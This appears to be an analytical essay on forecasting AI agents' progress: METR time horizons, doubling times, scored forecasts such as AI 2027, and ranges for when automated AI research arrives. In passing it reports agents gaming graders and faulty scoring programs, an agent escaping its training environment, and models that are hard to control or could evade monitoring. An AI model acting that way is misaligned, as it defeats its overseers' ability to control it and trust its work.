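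### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up more on coding and mathematics than on work that a program can't check, and METR's tests of judgment suggest the same.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, describes what could happen if this gap lasts. People learn to give AI the self-contained, checkable parts of their work, but still do the rest themselves. AI makes researchers only about twice as fast, because nobody knows how to train the taste and high-level strategy that long projects require. The world of 2035 is not drastically different from today's. In this scenario, AI also has especially great difficulty with tasks longer than a few hours. METR's latest results contradict that last point for software, but mostly on tasks that a program can score.

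Companies could get around the problem by having people or other models grade work that a program can't. But an agent might learn to impress the grader instead of doing good work, much as agents already exploit faulty scoring programs. Alternatively, skills that agents learn on checkable tasks might carry over to tasks that a program can't check. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually, both treat such transfer as important evidence. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view.

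Better judgment would mainly lower the closing horizon. Suppose a company would prefer agents with poor judgment to its researchers only once they reached a work-year horizon on METR's tasks, but agents with good judgment would need only a work-month. Training that fixed poor judgment would then close the window about 13 months earlier, even if METR's doubling time stayed the same. If METR adopted an evaluation that a model had designed, that would be a clear sign of better judgment.

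### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at a job over months, and a good one learns things nobody has written down. A language model's training ends before customers use it, so although it can read notes about earlier work, it doesn't normally get better at a company's work by doing it. The 2025 essay reported no obvious progress on long-term memory and predicted that AI able to replace people in nearly all jobs would need a breakthrough there. Its two examples of what agents would have to do are getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches and finding a way forward on a hard problem after several days of failed attempts.

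The ability to learn a project would also lower the closing horizon. METR measures agents' horizons against people who are new to a project, but an employer compares agents with staff who know it well. If a newcomer needs three days for what an experienced employee does in one, an agent that can't learn the project needs a horizon three times as long to replace that employee. Reaching it would take another 1.6 doublings, or nearly six months. An agent that learned as well as the employee would remove this delay.

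METR's chart might not show the improvement, because its tasks are self-contained and give an agent no earlier experience to draw on. A better sign would be an agent that did much better in its sixth month at a company than in its first, without an update to the underlying model.

Learning on the job could also be slow. Narayanan argues that agents will have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations. Companies must wait for those cases to occur, and customers may not want to bear an agent's mistakes while it learns. If he is right, doubling times for such work will depend partly on how quickly organisations let agents do it.

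### Many agents working together

The simplest way to use several agents is to give them all the same task and keep the best answer. Suppose four agents each have a 16% chance of success, their failures are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.84⁴, or 50%. If METR's curve has a slope of 1, a single agent has a 16% chance on tasks about five times as long as its 50% horizon. Using four agents would therefore make the 50% horizon about five times as long, a gain equal to more than eight months of progress.

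Failures on repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts could hardly have raised its success rate there above two-thirds. Without a program to check the answers, someone also still has to pick out the correct one.

Agents can also divide a project among themselves. This works well when the parts are separate, but the parts of a long project usually depend on one another, so some agent has to plan the division and notice when the parts don't fit together. A team of agents with poor judgment would find this as hard as a single such agent would.

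Adding agents therefore gives a one-off gain, equivalent to lowering the closing horizon. It would shorten the doubling time only if teams kept growing and the extra members kept helping. Larger teams are becoming affordable as the price of running AI falls, but that doesn't make them effective. Evidence of effectiveness would be a team finishing long projects on which a single agent fails even with the same total computing power.

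### A new method that causes a jump

Reasoning models brought both a sudden gain and faster growth afterwards. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected historical records on 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology to find out how common sudden gains are (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It classed a jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

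Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had a large, robust one. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. But the best chess programs' ratings never jumped by ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, wasn't a jump of that size either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

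The 32% figure is of little use for forecasting a window of a few years, because many of the records cover centuries. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1 in 600 chance of one over 20 months. Even that rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, since AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If a new record model appears every two months, this rate would give a 13% chance of at least one such jump among the ten models released in 20 months. The yearly rate is the better guide because models released two months apart have much less time to accumulate a century of progress than records set years apart.

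For agents, however, much smaller jumps matter. At the current pace, even a ten-year jump would be 33 doublings, while going from a working week to 100 work-years takes only about 12. Twenty months of progress arriving at once would be enough to go from a working week to a work-year, and AI Impacts didn't count jumps that small. The jump that came with reasoning models was three or four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about half a year of progress at the pace then. At the later pace of 15 points a year, it would be about three months.

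The survey supports a chance well below 1% that a leap worth a century of progress will end the window, but it provides no base rate for leaps worth one or two years. Forecasters can treat jumps like the one from reasoning models as part of a trend's ordinary error.

A jump may matter less than the faster progress that can follow it. After a new superconducting material appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. After a jump in 1956, the record speed of aircraft rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. A new method could therefore both bring agents closer to the closing horizon and shorten the doubling time. The sign of such a change would be a new kind of training, not just an impressive model, followed by several releases that stay above the old trend.

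### Errors that add up

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at most long tasks. If every step must go right and errors are independent, then

chance of success = (1 − error rate per step)^(number of steps)

| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

This calculation is too pessimistic, because agents can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing a 100-step task then rises from 37% to 90%. If a task that takes a person a working week involves 1,000 steps for an agent, GPT-6 Astra's 50% chance of completing such tasks would imply an uncorrected error rate of only about 0.07% per step.

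Correcting mistakes doesn't help when the first one does the damage. An agent can rerun a failed program, but it can't take back a payment or a confidential email. Narayanan thinks this explains much of why agents work well in some jobs and not in others. He found research agents more useful than shopping agents because a person can read a flawed report before acting on it. In 2025, he said he saw no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

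The need for reliability raises the closing horizon. On a METR curve with a slope of 1, the 98% horizon is 1/49 of the 50% horizon. If both double every 3.6 months, agents reach any given task length at 98% reliability about 20 months after they reach it at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gentler slope, with an 80% horizon about 1/12 of its 50% horizon, and extending its curve gives a delay of three years. These delays are only illustrations, because METR can't measure horizons at 98% reliability, and they would shrink if companies made agents better at checking their work.

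In the same conversation, Cotra suggested testing whether a small team could build an agent that reliably shops or plans a wedding, even if it checked everything three times and cost too much to sell. Narayanan said success would be very convincing, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. In ordinary business, the sign would be employers letting agents take costly, irreversible actions without prior approval.

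### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan co-wrote, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop and spread. He expects AI's effects to be gradual, over decades, because of the gap between what it can do and what organisations use it for. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so when AI takes over some tasks, employers redefine the job around those it can't yet do.

Slow adoption doesn't by itself lengthen the window. If a hospital waits ten years to use an agent that is better than its doctors, the agent was still better ten years earlier. Adoption affects agents' ability only if they need experience inside organisations to improve. In that case, slow adoption lengthens the doubling time for that work.

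But redefining jobs can raise the threshold at which the window closes. Cotra's example is the share of software problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve one type of problem, programmers use it for all problems of that type, so the problems left over are the ones it can't solve. Similarly, an employer choosing between an agent and an expert would compare the agent with an expert who also uses AI. That is a higher bar than an Automated Coder has to meet, because an Automated Coder only has to match programmers working without AI.

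Cotra disagrees with Narayanan mainly about where the large effects will start. The most cautious hospitals and law firms determine when AI replaces the last job, but AI companies can use agents for their own research long before that. In that case, the rest of the world might see little change until much more capable systems arrive.

Narayanan said he would change his mind substantially if AI companies rapidly gave their systems authority across broad areas, such as running teams, buying supplies and moving large sums of money. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, which is a step in that direction. But people still supervised that work, and research is only one of the areas he had in mind. Agents that approve spending or direct employees would be stronger evidence of the change he described.

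### Agreed limits on capability

Companies or governments could also lengthen the window on purpose. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

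OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. It describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so each can be calculated from the other. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using this measure, among others, a week earlier.

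凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned of drawbacks, including that perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. That difference is about a year of progress at the pace Anthropic's models kept until October 2025. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

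Kaplan also thinks companies could avoid the limit with almost no downside by making the measured loss worse without making a model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text poorly but could still be extremely capable. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other proposals for slowing AI.

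Finally, Kaplan worries that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

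A limit that worked would lengthen the doubling time, or stop progress while it applied. A six-month halt would delay the closing date by up to six months. The delay would be shorter if researchers used the time to develop better methods and then caught up. A perplexity limit alone would slow progress less than a halt, because reinforcement learning could continue.

There is no agreement to enforce yet. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI showed that it can stop on its own, at least temporarily, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its restricted training environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A numerical limit with outside inspectors would signal that a longer delay was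 likely.

### Withheld models

Holding back finished models is easier than agreeing on limits, and it is already happening. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some people want to stop training new ones.

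OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. These two kinds of delay could affect the window differently, because delaying training also slows internal models, while delaying only the release does not.

Suppose companies normally release a model three months after they start using it themselves, and that this lag grows to 15 months while the window is open. The public window then lasts a year longer, but the internal one closes on the same date as before, so the delay by itself gives safety researchers inside the company no extra time. The internal window might even close sooner if the company did research on the chips it would otherwise have used to serve customers, but selling fewer new models could also reduce the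 money available for chips.

Withholding models would also mislead anyone who relied on public measurements. If the lag before release grew by six months over a year, public models would show only six months of progress in that year. A true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 7.2 months, close to METR's original estimate, even though progress inside the laboratories hadn't slowed.

The US government can also lengthen the lag. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release but gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Thirty days is just over a quarter of the current doubling time. If the review began after the window opened, it would lengthen the public window by at most a month.

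In practice the government has gone further. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, and by July it was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

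Outsiders can't easily predict how long future delays will be. The government finalised its testing framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The most direct sign of growing delays would be companies using their models for longer before selling them.

Forecasters need figures from AI companies to follow the internal window. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies agree to slow down. If public releases slowed while AI's share of the research kept rising, it would be more likely that companies were withholding models than that progress had slowed.

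## How have forecasts about AI agents turned out?

Some of the forecasts about AI agents made since early 2025 with specific dates and numbers can now be checked. A fair score depends on both how far the middle of the forecast was from the outcome and whether the outcome fell inside the stated range. If a forecaster gave an outcome a 20% chance and it happened, the forecast was not seriously wrong, since such outcomes should happen one time in five.

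### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made many of these predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario. A slower outcome therefore doesn't by itself show that they were too confident.

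Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored the first year. They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario gave single figures, without ranges, for measures such as these:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
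| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, but the median pace of the individual predictions was 84%. The score for time horizons also depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score.

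A preliminary analysis in July 2026 raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%. Some of this increase may be because they had stopped scoring the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction that missed. Coding uplift was still far behind the other measures, mainly because the forecasters now think AI helped engineers less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

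The scenario's description of agents in 2025 was more accurate than its numbers. It predicted that agents would be impressive but unreliable, that personal assistants would struggle to attract users, and that coding agents would begin to change software work. Its mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies are less secure than the scenario predicted.

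### Forecasts of the time horizon

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought it plausible that agents would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, and that a single jump at OpenAI's o3 could explain the speedup. He lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

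Growth was faster than predicted. At the predicted rate, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to about 15 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours using METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. METR's November results instead gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week.

By then, Greenblatt had already raised his estimate of the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, he put it at just under 30%, or perhaps 26% on a stricter definition. After two large revisions, his estimate was almost exactly where it had started. He also said he had been wrong to expect horizons about four times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, because the ratio now looked more like 20.

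METR's own staff were also too cautious. Late in 2025, when the record 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen of them answered an informal poll about where it would be at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, which implies a median a little above 20 hours. A reader objected that this was far above the trend, and doubling every seven months would have produced only about nine hours after a year. If the 40-hour figure is right, the horizon has already passed both 16 and 32 hours.

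Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent progress might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative. That model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

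So far, Cotra's January forecast has been more accurate than her revised one. A time horizon of 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above her January median, at the very upper edge of her range, and at least 1.3 doublings below her revised forecast. The newest models may have longer horizons, and the year isn't quite over. But Cotra more than quadrupled her median largely because of one model whose horizon was very uncertain.

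### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the first 38 outcomes. Four of the 38 questions were about AI, but they covered language models and mathematical systems rather than agents doing long tasks.

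| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected clean technologies to improve faster than they did, and the experts were further off. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' better result on AI may therefore partly reflect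 a general tendency to expect fast progress.

A later panel of experts made a similar mistake about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

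According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was much closer, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This case is interesting because forecasting takes judgment, although companies can eventually score the answers and train on them.

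Forecasters have overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which analyses an earlier contest on a forecasting website, found that participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

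### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more openly than most, and its dates have moved in both directions. When AI 2027 came out, its model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly higher bar than an Automated Coder (AC). Lifland distrusted the model and forecast 2030 instead. In December 2025 the project replaced the model with a new one, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had.

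| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an AC | Lifland's median for an AC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

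By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time mattered more than lowering the threshold from three work-years to one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, so three work-years were 12.6 doublings away, or 69 months at the old pace. One work-year is 11 doublings away, or 44 months at the new pace. The shorter doubling time accounts for at least two-thirds of that 25-month difference. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half, partly because his model doesn't assume steady doubling.

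In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue agreed. His 80% range for an AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, according to the chart that Lifland and colleagues published. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland also wrote that his original forecast of 2030 now looked more accurate than the old model's forecast of 2028.

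Less than three months later, all the project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland now expected this harder milestone to arrive more than two years before his August median for an AC. The new date was near the early end of his August range, but still within it.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

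The project may have caused this miss by trying to correct an earlier one. Its December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. The original scenario had AI reaching the 1.7-fold speed-up around April 2027, as 新智元 reports. If METR is right, the speed-up came five months earlier than in that scenario, which the project had scored as too fast for most of the year.

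### The calculations behind the November dates

The November forecast combined several simple methods with the full model. Most of the simple methods extend a recent trend and assume that automation will not speed it up further.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress until AI's research taste matches that of the best human researchers | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
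| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the ECI speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method gives September when uncertainty about its inputs is included and July when it isn't. The third gives December if the staff's reports are accurate. It gives July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because the same speed-up would then have built up faster. The forecasters also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if AI software can keep accelerating its own improvement.

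The last row of the table comes from the full model, which simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about how AI improves. The forecasters kept only those in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and half of these reached a SAR by February 2027. This is earlier than the first method's date because AI in these runs typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and because the model includes further automation. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

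February is probably too early, because this filtering treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. If a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR's findings were 20 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, the chance would rise to only about 45%. Discounting the 4% because it came from a faulty model would also weaken the case for February, since that date comes from the same model. Lifland and colleagues were themselves still trying to find out where the model had gone wrong.

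The methods are also less independent than they look in the table. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation levels all come from inside Anthropic, which redacted much of the evidence behind the 1.7 figure. If Anthropic's internal measures exaggerate progress, most of these dates are too early.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving. Such large, sudden revisions suggest that forecasters either gave too little weight to earlier evidence or are now giving too much to one report.

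### Did following the trend beat judgment?

For comparison with the human forecasts, the table extrapolates for a year from January 2026, starting at Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and using each of METR's three doubling times. The last column compares these extrapolations with the reported 40 hours.

| Forecast for late 2026 | 50% horizon | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 (196 days) | 19 hours | 1.0 too low |
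| METR staff poll | just over 20 hours | about 1 too low |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours | 0.7 too low |
| Trend since 2023 (131 days) | 37 hours | 0.1 too low |
| Trend since 2024 (89 days) | 92 hours | 1.2 too high |
| Cotra, March | over 100 hours | at least 1.3 too high |

One of the three trends predicted better than any of the human forecasters, but the other two did no better than the forecasters' first predictions. The best trend started in 2023, and nobody could have known in January that this was the right starting year, so following a trend also took judgment. The trend with the longest history gave the lowest forecast, although longer histories have worked better on average for forecasting the costs of other technologies. The geometric mean of the three trends' forecasts was 40 hours. It was luck that this came so close to the actual result, but averaging does protect against choosing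 the worst starting year.

There is broader evidence from the tournament that began in 2022, where individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a program that simply extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the program. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple methods. The result is therefore only weak evidence about a fast-moving field like AI agents.

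Time-horizon forecasts were mostly off by about one doubling, or less than four months at the current pace. Errors about AI's effect on research look much larger. These matter more for a window that closes with a SAR, but they are harder to score because the outcome is an estimate. Neither kind of error has a consistent direction that forecasters could correct for. Forecasts for 2025 that assumed a rapid speed-up were mostly too fast, and the more cautious ones that followed were mostly too slow.

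These forecasts do not amount to many separate tests, because the score of every forecast in the last table depends on a single figure for GPT-6 Astra. That figure comes from a new task suite and has no published interval. The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Cotra now works at METR, whose data nearly all the forecasters use.

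Two more forecasts can be checked in early 2027. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this unlikely and says it would have been better if the company had made more precise predictions about the steps leading up to it. February 2027 will also test the filtered model, but only weakly, because half of its runs reach a SAR after that date.

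## How confident can a forecast of the window's length be?

Forecasts about agents have missed in both directions, so any date for the end of the window needs a range around it. The simplest way to build one is to estimate ranges for the doubling time and the number of doublings needed, then combine them using the duration formula, which multiplies the two.

### Combining two ranges

METR's estimates of the doubling time run from about 3 to 7 months, depending on which years they cover. If the window opened at a one-hour horizon, agents need about 7 doublings to reach a work-month and 11 to reach a work-year. The window would then last between 21 months (3 × 7) and 77 months (7 × 11).

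Those extremes overstate the uncertainty, because each requires both numbers to be at the edge of their ranges at once. Suppose that each range holds the middle 80% of the forecaster's probability, that the two are independent, and that both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances add. The width of each range is then

doubling time: ln(7 ÷ 3) = 0.85

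number of doublings: ln(11 ÷ 7) = 0.45

The squared width, which is proportional to variance, is 0.72 for the doubling time and 0.20 for the number of doublings. The doubling time therefore contributes 78% of the variance in log length. The two squares sum to 0.92, so the combined width is 0.96 and the top of the 80% range is 2.6 times the bottom. With a median of 40 months, the range is 25 to 65 months.

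The doubling time and the closing horizon may not be independent. Measured horizons might be growing fast because companies train agents on work that a program can check. The doubling time would then be short, but agents would need more doublings before they could replace researchers, so the errors would partly cancel. A correlation of −0.5 narrows the range to 28 to 58 months. If poor judgment both slows horizon growth and raises the closing horizon, the errors reinforce each other, and a correlation of 0.5 widens the range to 23 to 71 months.

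The calculation is different for the time left in the window. With a horizon of one working week, agents are 2.1 doublings from a work-month and 5.6 from a work-year. The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, so the closing threshold now contributes 59% of the variance. The median time left is 16 months, with an 80% range of 8 to 30 months. Deciding what would end the window therefore narrows the forecast more than measuring the doubling time precisely.

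These ranges are still too narrow, partly because the calculation treats the doubling time as unknown but constant. They imply a typical error of 13 to 18 months in a date 40 months away. Farmer and Lafond's results for other fast-improving technologies imply a typical error of more than 18 months in a date 36 months away.

### Allowing for a change of trend

A forecaster can account for a possible change by describing several cases, giving each a probability, and combining them into a mixture weighted by those probabilities. This example covers the time from a working week to a work-year.

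| Case | Probability | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| The current pace continues | 60% | 20 months |
| The pace doubles each year | 25% | 13 months |
| The pace falls to a third of today's | 15% | 60 months |

The 60% probability is close to what Lindy's law gives for a pace that began in April 2024. The other two probabilities are guesses. METR's findings at Anthropic are a reason to give acceleration more weight. Slower growth in computing power could produce the third case. Within each case, the 80% range runs from two-thirds to one and a half times the median.

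The next table compares the mixture with a single bell curve that has the same average and variance on a logarithmic scale.

| | Mixture | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 19 months | 21 months |
| 80% range | 11 to 53 months | 10 to 44 months |
| Chance of 30 to 48 months | 9% | 19% |
| Chance of more than 60 months | 7.5% | 3.4% |

The bell curve puts a lot of probability between 30 and 48 months, which is too late for the steady case and too early for the slow one. It also assigns a very long wait less than half the probability that the mixture does.

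The mixture also changes how a forecaster should react to waiting. If agents still haven't reached a work-year after 30 months, the probability of the slow case rises from 15% to 71%, and the median further wait is 21 months, slightly longer than it was at the start. A forecaster who uses a mixture like this and keeps pushing the date back may therefore be updating correctly.

In this example, the most likely closing date is 16 months away, the median is 19 months and the average is just over 25. A forecast that gives only one of these can mislead. Lifland described a similar problem with writing scenarios in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always follows the most likely outcome never includes it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%.

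Forecasters have little evidence for choosing the probabilities. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey on future acceleration with only eight experts and ten superforecasters. The choice matters most for the late end of the range. Raising the slow case's probability from 15% to 30%, and lowering the steady case's by the same amount, moves the median by only two months but the top of the 80% range from 53 to 69 months.

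### The random timing of discoveries

Even a forecaster who knew how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research could not name an exact date, because nobody knows when the next discovery will come. Li and colleagues turned the feedback equation into a model with separate discoveries. Each discovery arrives at a random time and improves AI software by the same percentage. Better software makes the next discovery arrive sooner on average, until the model diverges.

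They stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. The results depend heavily on the size of a typical discovery, which has no direct counterpart that anyone can measure. Like the equation, the model covers only the time after a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. The table uses the same example values as before, an r of 1.39 and a starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling.

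| Improvement from each discovery | Average time to divergence | 90% range | Discoveries needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 0.3 months |

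The date is predictable when progress consists of many small discoveries, because good and bad luck average out, but a long wait for the first discovery can delay everything when there are only a few large ones.

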